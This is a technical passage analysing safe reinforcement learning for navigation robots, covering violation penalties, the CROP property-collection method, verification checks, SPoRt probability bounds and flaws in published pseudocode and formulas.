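Under the forward rule for the robot with 11 beams, a uniform sample picks each of the ten unrestricted readings independently. One sampled state might have readings of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 on four neighbouring beams. Real rooms have walls and boxes, so neighbouring beams usually return similar distances. The network may behave badly in many sampled states that the robot will never meet, so the measured percentage can overstate the risk. Understating the risk is more dangerous. A policy could break a rule in only 1% of a region, but that 1% could be the corridor the robot drives through whenever it leaves its charging station.

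Corsi and colleagues warned in 2020 that the rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation" in normal use, because some states are more likely to appear than others. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues describe the value as a probability, but their example involves drawing inputs uniformly at random from the region, which isn't how a robot encounters states.

At the end of training, the violation rate was lower with the violation penalty than with the cost penalty, by about 2.2 percentage points with fixed obstacles and 4.6 with moving ones. Marchesini and colleagues report this as 1,320 and 2,760 fewer unsafe policy decisions. Each figure is the difference multiplied by 60,000, so both appear to count sampled states, and neither is a number of collisions avoided.

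Sampling from states the robot has visited would bring the value closer to a real probability. But it would give no information about neighbouring states the robot hasn't visited, and the reason for using a region was to include those states.

### Measuring depth instead of volume

In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) instead measure how deep inside the property's region the agent's current state lies. Their training system, Reintrainer, gives a larger penalty for breaking the property the further the state is from the region's edge. Inputs with more influence on the network's output count for more. For a property about several steps, the system also spreads the penalty back over the steps that led up to the violation.

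Reintrainer combines this with a second number, the gap, which it gets from formal verification between rounds of training. Suppose the output should be above 0 for every positive input. A verifier might find that the current network's output is guaranteed only to be above −5, and that after more training it is guaranteed to be above −2. The gap has shrunk from 5 to 2, which is useful to know even though both networks fail the original property.

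The depth measure can give too small a penalty for rules like the robot's forward rule. For each input, the formula gives 0 at both ends of the interval and reaches its maximum somewhere in between. The front reading's interval is 0 to 0.05, and 0 means that the robot is touching the wall. As written, the formula therefore adds nothing to the penalty for the front reading at the most dangerous point. A designer who notices this could avoid it by extending the interval below zero.

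On six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, Yang and colleagues trained policies that provably satisfied the property written for each task and earned at least as much reward as ordinary training. Ordinary training already satisfied the property on three of the six. The networks and properties were small enough to verify repeatedly during training, and people wrote all the properties in advance. Reintrainer shows that verification can guide training on small problems, but it doesn't reduce the task-level knowledge needed.

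### A penalty that depends on the policy

In a Markov decision process, the reward for taking an action in a state is fixed. The violation penalty breaks this assumption because it depends on what the current policy would do throughout the region. If the robot repeats an action in the same state a thousand updates later, the penalty may differ. Standard convergence results for reinforcement learning don't cover such a reward, and the algorithm's predictions of future reward go out of date as the policy changes.

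The usual solution is to add the missing information to the state. The full policy is far too long to add because it consists of thousands of network weights, so researchers testing the violation penalty tried a short "fingerprint" made up of the policy's action probabilities in the current state and the number of training steps so far. The idea comes from work on several agents learning at the same time, where each agent faces a similar problem. The robot with the fingerprint learned more slowly and performed worse within the same training time, so the researchers removed it.

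The fingerprint is also only a partial fix, because the penalty depends on what the policy does across the whole region, and its action in one state doesn't determine its actions in the others. The better argument for the plain version is that PPO makes small updates, so the penalty changes slowly, and that the training runs did produce good policies.

A related weakness is that the penalty under a hand-written property does not depend on the robot's action. The sampled states determine its size, so at a given step it is the same whether the robot drives at the wall or turns away. PPO can therefore learn from the penalty to enter the region less often or leave it sooner, but the penalty does not directly push PPO to lower the forward score in the sampled states themselves. A collision that creates a new property is different because the action itself triggers the penalty.

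### Guarantees for a policy that keeps changing

The sample-size formula applies to one fixed policy. Updating the network changes the policy, so the old samples prove nothing about the new one.

For the violation value, drawing new samples easily fixes this. Even a guarantee for a whole training run is practical. To have 99% confidence that a million successive estimates are all within 0.05 of their true values, we divide the permitted failure probability in the formula by a million, which raises the number of samples per estimate from 1,060 to 3,823. But this guarantees only the accuracy of the penalty and doesn't limit how often the robot will crash.

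Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, address that second question. Their property covers a whole episode: the agent must reach a goal in time without entering a hazard on the way. Harm that builds up over many steps therefore counts too. They start with a base policy that is already fairly safe and run it for N episodes. If none of these violates the property, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of a violation in a new episode is at most ε, where

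β = (1 − ε)^N

At 99% confidence, with 1,000 episodes that all satisfy the property, ε is about 0.46%. A similar formula applies when a few episodes violate the property.

The next step carries this bound over to a new policy. Suppose that in every state, the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. The probability of a particular episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the resulting state. A new policy changes only the action probabilities. Over T steps, any given episode can therefore become at most α^T times as likely. Adding up all the episodes that violate the property gives

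P(violation under the new policy) ≤ ε·α^T

SPoRt requires no knowledge of the environment, as long as the environment stays the same. At each step, it replaces the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones within the limit α, so the bound holds during and after training.

The exponent makes the bound loose. In the experiment, the base policy had a bound of 0.009 and episodes lasted at most 21 steps. With α = 1.12, the bound rose to about 0.1, and with α = 1.25 it reached 1, which guarantees nothing. In tests over the same range, the actual violation probability stayed below about 0.025. At α = 1.12, the agent reached its goal only slightly faster, in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. A policy trained under the limit stayed about as safe in tests even at α = 100 and needed only 12 steps, but the formula couldn't guarantee that safety.

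The navigation episodes of Marchesini and colleagues can last 500 steps. To keep the bound from growing more than tenfold over that many steps, α would have to be at most 1.0046, which leaves almost no room to learn. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only short episodes. It also requires policies that choose actions at random. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action gives the others a probability of zero, and no finite α allows a switch to one of them. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, and the bound doesn't cover that policy's training.

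## Collecting and merging properties during training

Tests of the violation penalty so far relied mostly on properties written by hand before training. Also in 2023, Marzari and colleagues tried to do without hand-written properties. Their method, CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), starts every training episode with an empty list of properties. It adds a property when the robot collides with something and refines the list by merging properties that describe similar situations. Harm is again immediate in their navigation tasks.

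### From a collision to a property

CROP runs alongside an ordinary training algorithm, which was PPO in all the experiments. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It reads the cost signal. If the cost is zero, training continues as usual.
2. If the cost is positive, it looks up the previous state and the action the robot took there.
3. It puts a small box around that previous state. An input with the value x gets the interval from x − w to x, where w is a fixed initial width.
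4. It adds the postcondition that the policy must not choose that action anywhere in the box.
5. It compares the new property with those already collected in the episode that forbid the same action. If one of them is similar, it merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new property separately.
6. It estimates the violation value by sampling from the properties that contain the unsafe state, and subtracts the result from the reward.

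Suppose the five-beam robot has readings of 0.8, 0.9, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.7, goes forward and hits a box. With w = 0.05, the new property forbids going forward when the front reading is between 0 and 0.05, the one next to it is between 0.02 and 0.07, and so on for the other inputs.

The box extends only downwards from the state. Marzari explains in the thesis that this leaves out configurations that may be impossible. It also makes sense for distance readings, where lower means closer. If going forward caused a collision at a reading of 0.05, it would also cause one at 0.03. For the heading to the goal, "downwards" means towards one side, and there is no reason to prefer that side.

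Step 2 always treats the last action as the mistake. This works when a robot collides immediately after a wrong move, but not when the real mistake came earlier.

### When two properties merge

A robot can hit things by going forward in very different situations, such as facing a wall or clipping a box on its left. A single property covering both would be too broad, so CROP needs a rule for keeping them apart. It treats two properties as *not* similar if both of these conditions hold for at least one input:

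- At least one of the two intervals lies entirely inside a "potentially unsafe" interval ψ, which is 0 to 0.09 in the published example.
- The gap between the two intervals is larger than a threshold β, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

In the published example, the first reading is between 0.95 and 1 in one property and between 0.04 and 0.09 in the other. The second interval lies inside ψ, and the gap is 0.95 − 0.09 = 0.86, so the properties stay separate.

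If two properties are similar, CROP takes the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound for each input. The table shows a merge of the property from the example above with one from a second collision, in which the readings were 0.9, 0.75, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.3. (The second collision is invented, but the result is the merged property that Marzari and colleagues print.)

| Input | First collision | Second collision | Gap | Inside ψ? | Merged |
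| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₀ | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.05 | neither | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| x₁ | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.10 | neither | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| x₂ (front) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0 | both | 0 to 0.06 |
| x₃ | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 | both | 0 to 0.07 |
| x₄ | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.35 | neither | 0.25 to 0.70 |

The readings for x₄ are far apart, but this does not prevent the merge because neither is inside ψ. The merged property mainly describes what the two collisions had in common, an obstacle in front and slightly to one side. A designer does something similar by leaving irrelevant inputs free. If the robot hits the same wall twice with the goal in different directions, merging will usually widen the goal intervals too. CROP can therefore recover part of what a designer knows about which inputs matter.

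Most of the merged box consists of states that the robot has never been in. Its volume is about 91 times that of the two original boxes together, so roughly 99% of it lies outside them. This share grows quickly with the number of inputs. The robot in the experiments had 23 inputs. If two boxes lie side by side on every one of them, the merged box has 2²³ (more than eight million) times the volume of either. Ten thousand random samples from it would almost certainly all miss both original boxes, and the penalty would depend entirely on states around which nobody has observed a collision.

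This is harmless in the worked example, because every state in the merged box has an obstacle close in front. But the rule can also produce a wrong property. Suppose the robot drives forward with a front reading of 0.10 and everything else clear, and collides because the obstacle is moving towards it. Later in the episode, the same thing happens with a reading of 0.10 on the next beam, x₁. Both collisions produce an interval from 0.05 to 0.10, which extends just beyond ψ. No input then meets the first condition, so CROP merges the two properties. In the merged property, x₁ and x₂ each run from 0.05 to 1 and the other readings run from 0.95 to 1, so it forbids going forward in an empty room.

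To prevent such merges, ψ must include every distance from which one step can end in a collision. The largest such distance depends on the top speeds of the robot and the obstacles. The designer of the hand-written forward rule used the same kind of information to arrive at 0.05.

Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, use a simpler rule without ψ. Their method, ε-retrain, also collects boxes around failures, but uses them as starting points for later training episodes. Two boxes count as similar only if, for every input, their lower bounds differ by at most β and their upper bounds do too. When a new box of width w merges with an older one, the merged interval is therefore at most w + β wide. With w = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.15, which prevents the empty-room error. The rule avoids overly broad properties but gives up most of the generalisation.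 For example, it would keep the two collisions in the table apart because their x₄ readings differ by 0.4.

### A mistake in the printed algorithm

Step 5 above describes what CROP is evidently meant to do, but the pseudocode that Marzari and colleagues published never stores any properties. The instruction to store a new property is inside a loop over the properties already in the list. The list starts empty, so the loop never runs.

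Starting with a non-empty list would not help. The loop checks only stored properties whose region contains the state before the collision. The new box also contains that state, so the two boxes overlap on every input and the gap between them is always zero. The similarity rule would never separate any two properties, so the program would never reach the instruction to store a new one.

The intention is still clear. The published examples compare properties whose regions are far apart, which this loop would never do, and the experiments counted many collected properties. The pseudocode for ε-retrain follows the expected order, merging if a similar box exists and storing the result either way. Marzari's thesis repeats the original loop for CROP, so anyone who reimplements the method from either text has to correct the loop first.

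### A penalty after each collision

With the earlier study's hand-written properties, the robot received a penalty whenever it entered a dangerous region. CROP estimates the violation value only after a collision, so its penalty occurs when an ordinary collision cost would, but varies in size between 0 and 1.

This variation helps distinguish collisions caused by exploration from those caused by the policy's usual behavior. PPO explores by sometimes choosing actions at random, so a robot can hit a wall through an action that its policy would normally avoid. The violation value is the share of sampled states in which the unsafe action has the highest score. If "forward" scores highest in 5% of them, the penalty is 0.05, and if it does in 90%, the penalty is 0.9. A fixed penalty would be the same for both collisions.

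### Emptying the list

CROP deletes all collected properties at the start of each episode, because the list could otherwise grow without limit. This has several consequences.

CROP can merge only collisions from the same episode, so merging requires the episode to continue after the robot's first collision. In the CROP experiments it always did, because the robot could pass through the obstacles. Marchesini and colleagues had also used rooms in which a collision ended the episode. In such a room, CROP would never hold more than one property, so it would never merge any.

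The policy also has to encode everything the robot learned. If the robot collides in the corridor in one episode and returns in a later one, it has no stored property about the corridor. Only the network's weights have changed, and if they have not changed enough, the robot has to collide again to receive another penalty.

Training doesn't produce a complete list of properties that an engineer could read or a verifier could check. Marzari and colleagues instead verified the finished policies against five hand-written properties. This was a fair test, because CROP had not trained on them. But the evaluation still needed a designer to write properties, which CROP was supposed to make unnecessary.

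A method does not have to discard the boxes it collects. ε-retrain keeps them across episodes and merges them to keep their number manageable. In the navigation task, Marzari and colleagues later used three of these boxes as preconditions for formal verification. They still had to supply the postcondition themselves, as the lowest speeds that would lead to a collision. PPO trained with restarts chose speeds that would cause a collision in 0.22% of the worst box, compared with 0.59% for plain PPO.

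Restarting from stored failures worked very well on some tasks and badly on one. The following shares of training steps in which the policy broke its cost limit are for a constrained version of PPO, averaged over 50 runs:

| Task | Without restarts | With restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one-legged runner with a speed limit) | 57% | 4% |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner with a speed limit) | 33% | 0% |
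| robot navigation | 46% | 44% |
| power grid | 44% | 59% |

These results show that stored failures can be useful after the episode in which they occurred. But restarting an episode near a failure is a different use of stored failures from keeping a permanent list of them, so the results don't show how CROP would perform with such a list.

A list of regions can also protect a robot after training. In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) search a finished policy for regions where it behaves unsafely, then add a controller that corrects any action leading into them or into a detected obstacle. For a simulated aquatic drone trained with plain PPO, this reduced the collision rate from 11.2% to zero, while the success rate stayed about the same. The regions come from analysing the trained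 network, not from collisions during training, so the correction does not use CROP's temporary list.

### The 2023 experiments

The simulated robot received 21 distance readings covering a full circle, plus the distance and heading to the goal. Its six actions were going forward, turning left or right while moving, turning left or right on the spot, and standing still. Marzari and colleagues compared four versions of PPO: one with CROP, one with a violation penalty using hand-written properties, one with a fixed penalty for each collision, and one with a Lagrange multiplier. They trained each version ten times in a room with fixed obstacles and ten times in a room with moving ones.

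They then verified the trained policies against the five hand-written properties. Each value in the table is the share of a region in which the policy chose the forbidden action, so the worst possible sum across the five properties is 5.

| Forbidden action | CROP, moving obstacles | Hand-written, moving obstacles | CROP, fixed obstacles | Hand-written, fixed obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
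| forward | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| right | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| left | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| forward and right | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| forward and left | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| sum | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.89 |

The fixed penalty gave sums of 2.17 with moving obstacles and 2.58 with fixed ones, and the constrained method gave 2.03 and 2.22. CROP was therefore the safest of the four methods by this measure, even though one of the others was trained on the properties used in the test.

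The collected properties have only a small lead over the hand-written ones. If the results for the five properties varied independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference between the sums of about 0.12 with moving obstacles, where the actual difference was 0.17, and about 0.17 with fixed obstacles, where it was 0.15. It is safer to conclude that the collected properties were about as good as the hand-written ones in these rooms, which is a good result for a method that needs no list of rules.

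The hand-written properties did slightly better on the plain left and right turns. If these are the turns on the spot, the reason may be that a robot seldom hits anything while making them, so training would rarely collect a property that forbids them. The hand-written properties forbid them anyway, perhaps unnecessarily.

The paper also reports that CROP led to 180 fewer collisions than the hand-written properties with fixed obstacles, and 11,740 fewer than the fixed penalty. As in the earlier study, these figures count decisions in sampled states, not actual collisions.

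### The unseen course

The largest difference appeared when the robots ran on a course they had not seen in training. The last column gives the costs from the earlier study by Marchesini and colleagues, which used the same type of course.

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost | Cost in the earlier study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 | not tested |
| fixed penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 25.5 |
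| constrained method | 4.0 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| violation penalty, hand-written properties | 8.2 | 84.9 | 17.9 |

The violation penalty went from the lowest cost to by far the highest, and the spread of 28.6 between runs is much too small to explain this. Several things had changed:

- The robot now had 21 readings all around it, instead of 11 that did not cover the full circle. This probably explains why the costs for the fixed penalty and the constrained method fell so much, but it should have helped the violation penalty too.
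- In the earlier study, every collision also generated a property of its own. The hand-written version in the CROP study had only its five fixed properties.
- The forward rule printed in the CROP paper is much narrower than the earlier one. If the experiment used regions of that shape, they missed many dangerous states.
- The earlier study tested the best policy from each run, while the CROP study reported averages over the trained policies.

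The missing generated properties are the most likely cause. Without them, a collision outside the five regions brings no penalty, so the robot has an incentive to take short cuts through obstacles that the rules don't cover. A course with obstacles of new shapes would offer many such short cuts. This is a guess, because no experiment changed these factors one at a time.

The comparison of 84.9 with 1.8 is therefore evidence against relying on five fixed rules alone, but much weaker evidence about the earlier method. The comparison with 15 hand-written properties in Marzari's thesis tests that method better, because one version also generated a property for each collision. CROP reached more goals than that version and ended with fewer collisions. This supports dropping the hand-written properties, but it doesn't show what merging contributes, because no version collected properties without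 merging them.

The fixed penalty also compares better with CROP than the headline figure suggests. It requires one number and no boxes, and it came close to CROP on both goals and cost. CROP's improvement was useful but modest, with a cost of 0.20 per goal reached compared with 0.29 for the fixed penalty.

### Later experiments

The 2025 journal paper by Marzari and colleagues extends this work, and Marzari's 2026 thesis gives the details. The robot now had 22 distance readings, and the comparison included two more methods. RCPO (reward constrained policy optimisation) subtracts a cost from the reward and adjusts the cost's weight with a Lagrange multiplier. P3O (penalised PPO) uses a penalty that depends on how far the estimated cost is from the limit. The table gives the verified violation values of the best trained policies, averaged over the three hand-written properties for forward,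 left and right.

| Training method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CROP | 1.01% | 0.03% |
| P3O | 1.10% | 0.08% |
| constrained method | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| RCPO | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| fixed penalty | 2.93% | 0.10% |

CROP's average on the hand-written properties fell from about 33% in 2023 to around 1% in this test, but most of the drop probably doesn't come from better training. Before the test, Marzari tightened the regions of the hand-written properties, using information from the properties that CROP had collected. The old and new percentages therefore refer to different regions and cannot be compared. The change may also give CROP an advantage, since its own experience helped shape the test.

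Tightening the regions in this way may be one of the better uses of the method. A designer can write a first version of a rule, let the robot train, and then correct the bounds according to where the collisions happened, so the final rule draws on both the designer's knowledge and the robot's experience.

With fixed obstacles, CROP and the three methods with a cost limit are nearly tied. They differ more in usefulness. On the unseen course, CROP reached 8.8 goals at a cost of 1.8, compared with 6.3 goals at a cost of 2.3 for P3O and 4.9 goals at a cost of 2.1 for RCPO. The constrained method was safer than CROP on the right-turn property (0.5% against 1.81%), but Marzari found that it did this by standing still.

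CROP and its sampling added at most 30% to the training time of plain PPO. Marzari describes the extra time as comparable to the time competing methods take to learn to predict costs.

The other tests were three standard benchmark tasks in which a simulated ball, car or two-legged runner must move without breaking a safety limit. Over ten runs on each, CROP gave the best balance of reward and cost, while the constrained method sometimes exceeded its limit. These tasks matter because nobody had to work out which postures or speeds were dangerous. Marzari used the same settings as for navigation. If these included a ψ of 0 to 0.09, it is unclear what the interval meant here, because a distance near 0 signals danger but a joint angle near 0 usually doesn't. The good results may mean that CROP tolerates a poorly chosen ψ, at least when the list lasts for only one episode.

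Marzari also transferred the navigation policies to a physical Turtlebot 3. When the way ahead looked clear, the robot trained with the constrained method tended to take the shortest path and often hit the corners of obstacles, while the robot trained with CROP took a longer way round. These were video demonstrations of selected difficult situations, so they give no collision rate.

### What the designer still supplies

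Marzari describes CROP as collecting properties "without relying on a system designer". This is true of the rules themselves, since nobody has to write down that an obstacle on the left makes a left turn dangerous. The robot finds out by turning left. But people still make several choices that determine which rules it can find:

- **The cost signal.** CROP cannot collect a property about a harm that the signal leaves out.
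- **The initial width w.** Marzari calls it an arbitrarily small value that merging will reshape. Merging can only enlarge a box, however, so a width that is too large at the start stays too large. The ε-retrain paper suggests basing the width on information such as the precision of the sensors.
- **The threshold β.** Marzari and colleagues chose 0.1 because it gave a good balance between the number of properties and the information in them. Finding such a value on a new task requires trial runs, and these involve collisions as well.
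- **The interval ψ.** It marks which readings are dangerous, so it contains some of the same knowledge as a hand-written precondition.
- **The meaning of "the same action".** This is obvious with six actions. A drone or a runner chooses motor forces from a continuous range, and somebody has to decide how close two choices must be for a property to forbid both.

Making these choices takes much less work than writing a full list of rules. A single ψ can serve for all directions, while hand-written properties need a separate region for each action. The designer also doesn't need to know how the machine moves, which is the hardest part of writing rules for a robot with many joints. The cost signal is the only one of these choices that tuning can't replace, and the constrained methods depend on it just as much.

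To make this saving, CROP needs at least one unsafe event for every property, whereas a hand-written property can apply before the first accident. The thesis reports that CROP's collision rate fell more slowly than those of the other methods early in training, because the robot first had to experience different kinds of collision. In a simulator, unsafe events use only computing time. On a physical robot they require repairs, and for the surgical tasks they would be unacceptable outside a simulator.

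Learning requires more unsafe actions in states where several actions are dangerous. At the end of the narrow corridor, the robot has to hit the wall once with each of its three actions before the list forbids them all, and each new episode starts with an empty list.

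## States with several unsafe actions

Suppose the three-action robot keeps rolling while it turns, and it has driven into a corner with one wall in front and another on its left. Going forward or turning left causes a collision on the next step, and only a right turn is safe.

The unsafe set U(s) contains every action that is unsafe in state s. In this corner, U(s) = {forward, left}. The robot still has a safe action here, unlike in states where U(s) contains every action.

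The policy must choose an action outside U(s). A verifier can check this if somebody knows U(s) and has written the rule correctly, but learning U(s) from collisions is much harder.

### Two formulas for one rule

Marchesini and colleagues write the rule against an action k as

yₖ < yᵢ for every other action i

so k must have the lowest score of all. With one unsafe action, this is merely stricter than necessary. In the corner, it is contradictory. "Not forward" requires y₀ < y₁, and "not left" requires y₁ < y₀. No network can satisfy both in any state, so even a robot that always turns right would fail verification.

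The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues uses a weaker formula for the same kind of robot. For an action k, it is

max{ yᵢ : i ≠ k } > yₖ

Now k can have any score, as long as some other action scores higher. If the scores are 2 for forward, 1 for left and 3 for right, the robot turns right and both rules hold. Under the 2023 formula, "not forward" fails in this state because left scores lower than forward.

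Assume no scores are tied, and let c be the chosen action, which has the highest score. Applying the weaker formula to every k in U(s) is then equivalent to requiring that c lies outside U(s).

- Suppose the formula holds for every k in U(s). If c were in U(s), the formula for k = c would require another action to score higher than c. No action does, so c lies outside U(s).
- Suppose instead that c lies outside U(s), and take any k in U(s). Then c and k are different actions, and c scores higher. The highest score among the actions other than k is therefore above yₖ, so the formula holds for k.

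If a safe and an unsafe action tie for the highest score, the formula fails, which errs on the side of caution.

The contradiction probably did no harm in 2023, because the sampling procedure counts a violation only when the forbidden action has the highest score, which is exactly when the weaker formula fails. The stricter formula is a problem mainly for someone who copies it into a verifier.

### Checking a whole set

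A verifier searches for a counterexample, a state where *at least one* action in U(s) has the highest score. For the corner, it can search separately for forward and for left, as Katz and colleagues' verifier could for each turn in the ACAS Xu rule against two strong turns.

It is easy to confuse "and" with "or" when a state has several unsafe actions. The survey defines the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but its navigation example gives the inequality for the safe ones. A reader has to reverse that inequality and, if there is more than one unsafe action, also change "and" to "or". A verifier that looked for a state where forward *and* left both have the highest score would find only ties, and would pass almost any network.

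Another technique computes an interval for each output that contains every value the output can take in the region. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, apply it to a small network with two unsafe outputs, one worse than the other:

| Output | Status | Interval in the original region | Interval in a wider region |
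| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | potentially unsafe | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | safe | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | safe | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
| 4 | completely unsafe | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | safe | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

In the original region, output 2 is always at least 7.8, and the unsafe outputs, 1 and 4, never exceed 7.4. One calculation therefore rules out both unsafe outputs, though it doesn't determine whether the network chooses 2 or 5. In the wider region, the calculation rules out output 4 but not output 1, and an exact search confirmed that the network chooses output 1 in a small part of that region. An ordinary check would only report a failure there, while this method also shows that output 4, the worse of the two, never occurs.

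A set of unsafe actions can guide training as well. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, take a policy that is safe on one task and retrain it for another, without letting it become unsafe on the first. They require the highest-scoring action to be one of the safe ones. This condition is either true or false, so it gives a training algorithm no direction. They therefore use P, the total probability that the policy gives to all the safe actions. If there are m safe actions, the policy's top choice is certain to be safe when

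P > m / (m + 1)

This works because the likeliest safe action has a probability of at least P/m, while no unsafe action can have a probability above 1 − P. P/m exceeds 1 − P exactly when P is above the threshold. The corner has one safe action, so the threshold there is 1/2. A policy below it may still be safe, for example if it gives the right turn a probability of 0.4 and the other two actions 0.3 each.

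SafeAdapt then finds a range for each network weight such that every policy within those ranges meets the condition, and keeps the weights within them during retraining. One test was Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. A square between two holes has two unsafe moves. After ordinary retraining on a new layout, the policy chose a safe move in only 88% of the old layout's states that had an unsafe one. With SafeAdapt, it did so in all of them and solved the new layout equally well.

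The guarantee depends on a complete list of unsafe moves, which Anisimov and colleagues supply in advance. People also labeled each output in the five-output example as safe or unsafe. Both methods use an unsafe set that is already known, but a robot that learns from its collisions has to discover that set.

### One collision reveals one action

If the six-action robot from the CROP experiments had its wheels at the front and a long tail, and stood very close to the front wall of the corner, four of its six actions would be unsafe. Going forward or making either moving turn would hit the front wall, and turning right on the spot would swing the tail into the wall on the left. Only turning left on the spot and standing still would be safe.

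Suppose the robot keeps returning to this state, and each time tries a random action that it has not yet tried there. With n actions, of which k are unsafe, the average number of collisions before the first safe action is

k / (n − k + 1)

In a random ordering of all the actions, consider a group made up of one unsafe action and the n − k safe ones. Each action in the group is equally likely to come first, so the unsafe action comes before all the safe ones with probability 1/(n − k + 1). Adding this up over the k unsafe actions gives the formula. For the robot with the tail, the result is 4/3.

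| Unsafe actions out of six | Average collisions before a safe action | Collisions to learn the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 5 |

Finding one safe action takes far fewer collisions than learning the whole set. But the first safe action may not be useful. Standing still, for example, is safe but earns no reward, so the robot has an incentive to keep trying the other actions.

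Actual training is less efficient than this because PPO can repeat an action that has already failed. If the robot chose uniformly at random every time, it would average k/(n − k) = 2 collisions before its first safe action, and 8.3 collisions before each of the four unsafe actions had failed at least once. However, a collected property covers a whole region, so the robot doesn't have to repeat these collisions at every point in the corner, provided that the same actions are unsafe throughout.

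A list of collected properties also does not distinguish an action that the robot has tried at least once without harm from one that it has never tried. Neither appears in the list, so both seem to be allowed, even though nothing is known about the untried action.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar problem for agents that train with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. A blocked action brings no negative reward, so the agent can mistake it for a safe alternative. Shielding improved performance during learning in every case, but in most experiments the final policies behaved less safely than those of agents trained without a shield. The robot in the corner also has no bad experience to teach it to avoid the action, in its case because it hasn't tried the action yet.

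### Penalising one action favours the others

A PPO policy turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If training lowers the score for going forward and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probabilities of all the other actions grow by the same factor. With invented numbers for the robot with the tail, this might look as follows:

| Action | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
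| --- | --- | --- |
| forward (unsafe) | 60% | 10% |
| left while moving (unsafe) | 25% | 56% |
| right while moving (unsafe) | 5% | 11% |
| right on the spot (unsafe) | 4% | 9% |
| left on the spot (safe) | 3% | 7% |
| standing still (safe) | 3% | 7% |

The probability of going forward has fallen by a factor of six, but the probability of a collision has only fallen from 94% to 86.5%. A robot that always takes the most likely action still hits the wall, but now by turning left instead of going forward. If this happens throughout the region, the violation value for "not forward" drops from 1 to 0, and a verifier confirms that the policy fully satisfies the property.

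Pore and colleagues trained some surgical policies on only a subset of the limits, and these policies may have failed in a similar way. They stopped crossing one boundary but crossed another far more often.

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes the same shift in a method that lowers the estimated values of actions involved in unsafe behaviour, which makes the agent more likely to select the alternatives next. The method eventually converges to a safe policy with the highest reward if one exists and the agent can try every action in every state infinitely often. In the corner, training would penalise the unsafe actions one after another until a safe one had the highest estimated value. The result does not limit the number of collisions during training.

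If none of the highest-reward policies is safe, the values may keep oscillating instead. This could realistically happen in a room with obstacles that the agent can pass through, where the quickest route to the goal may go through one of them.

### A penalty that shrinks as the list grows

Collecting a property for every unsafe action should solve this problem, but the sampling estimate can then make the penalty smaller. The algorithm draws m samples for each property that matches the current state, and the estimate is the share of all these samples that are violations. The published algorithm is unclear about which properties each sample must satisfy. The most natural reading is that it checks a sample only against the property it came from.

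Suppose that k properties cover the same region and that each forbids a different unsafe action. Let qⱼ be the share of the region in which the policy chooses unsafe action j. The m samples for property j then contain about m·qⱼ violations, so the estimate is

(m·q₁ + … + m·qₖ) / (m·k) = (q₁ + … + qₖ) / k

If the policy chooses an unsafe action everywhere in the region, the shares add up to 1 and the estimate is 1/k. For the robot with the tail, the estimate is 0.25 instead of 1.

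The penalty therefore falls as the robot learns more about the corner. If the policy always goes forward and the list contains only "not forward", the penalty is 1. When exploration leads to a collision on a left turn, the list gains a second property and the penalty falls to 1/2, even though the policy still always goes forward. The penalty falls to 1/3 after the third property and 1/4 after the fourth.

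The fix is to treat the forbidden actions as a set. The program checks each sampled state against every property whose region contains it, and counts the state once if the policy chooses any of the forbidden actions. A policy that always acts unsafely then breaks a rule in all m·k samples, so the estimate is 1. The extra work is comparing a few numbers with the bounds of some boxes.

The published algorithm could also be read as already checking every sample against all the matching properties. On a shared region, this also gives 1. But where regions only partly overlap, it would apply some rules to states outside their regions, so it would need its own correction. In a later version of the pseudocode, Marzari handles the properties one at a time and compares each sample only with that property's forbidden action, so at least that version has the dilution problem.

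CROP may avoid this problem in practice. Marzari and colleagues say its penalty uses the properties that match both the state and the action of a collision. These properties all forbid the same action, so the average doesn't mix different actions. However, the penalty then covers only the action that caused the collision. Suppose the policy turns left while moving in 90% of the corner region and goes forward in the other 10%. After a forward collision, the penalty is only 0.1, although the policy makes an unsafe choice everywhere in the region.

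### Merged boxes that forbid everything

Merging can cause the opposite error by forbidding every action in a state where one of them is safe. For example, if a robot can only swerve left or swerve right, merging can forbid both when only one is unsafe.

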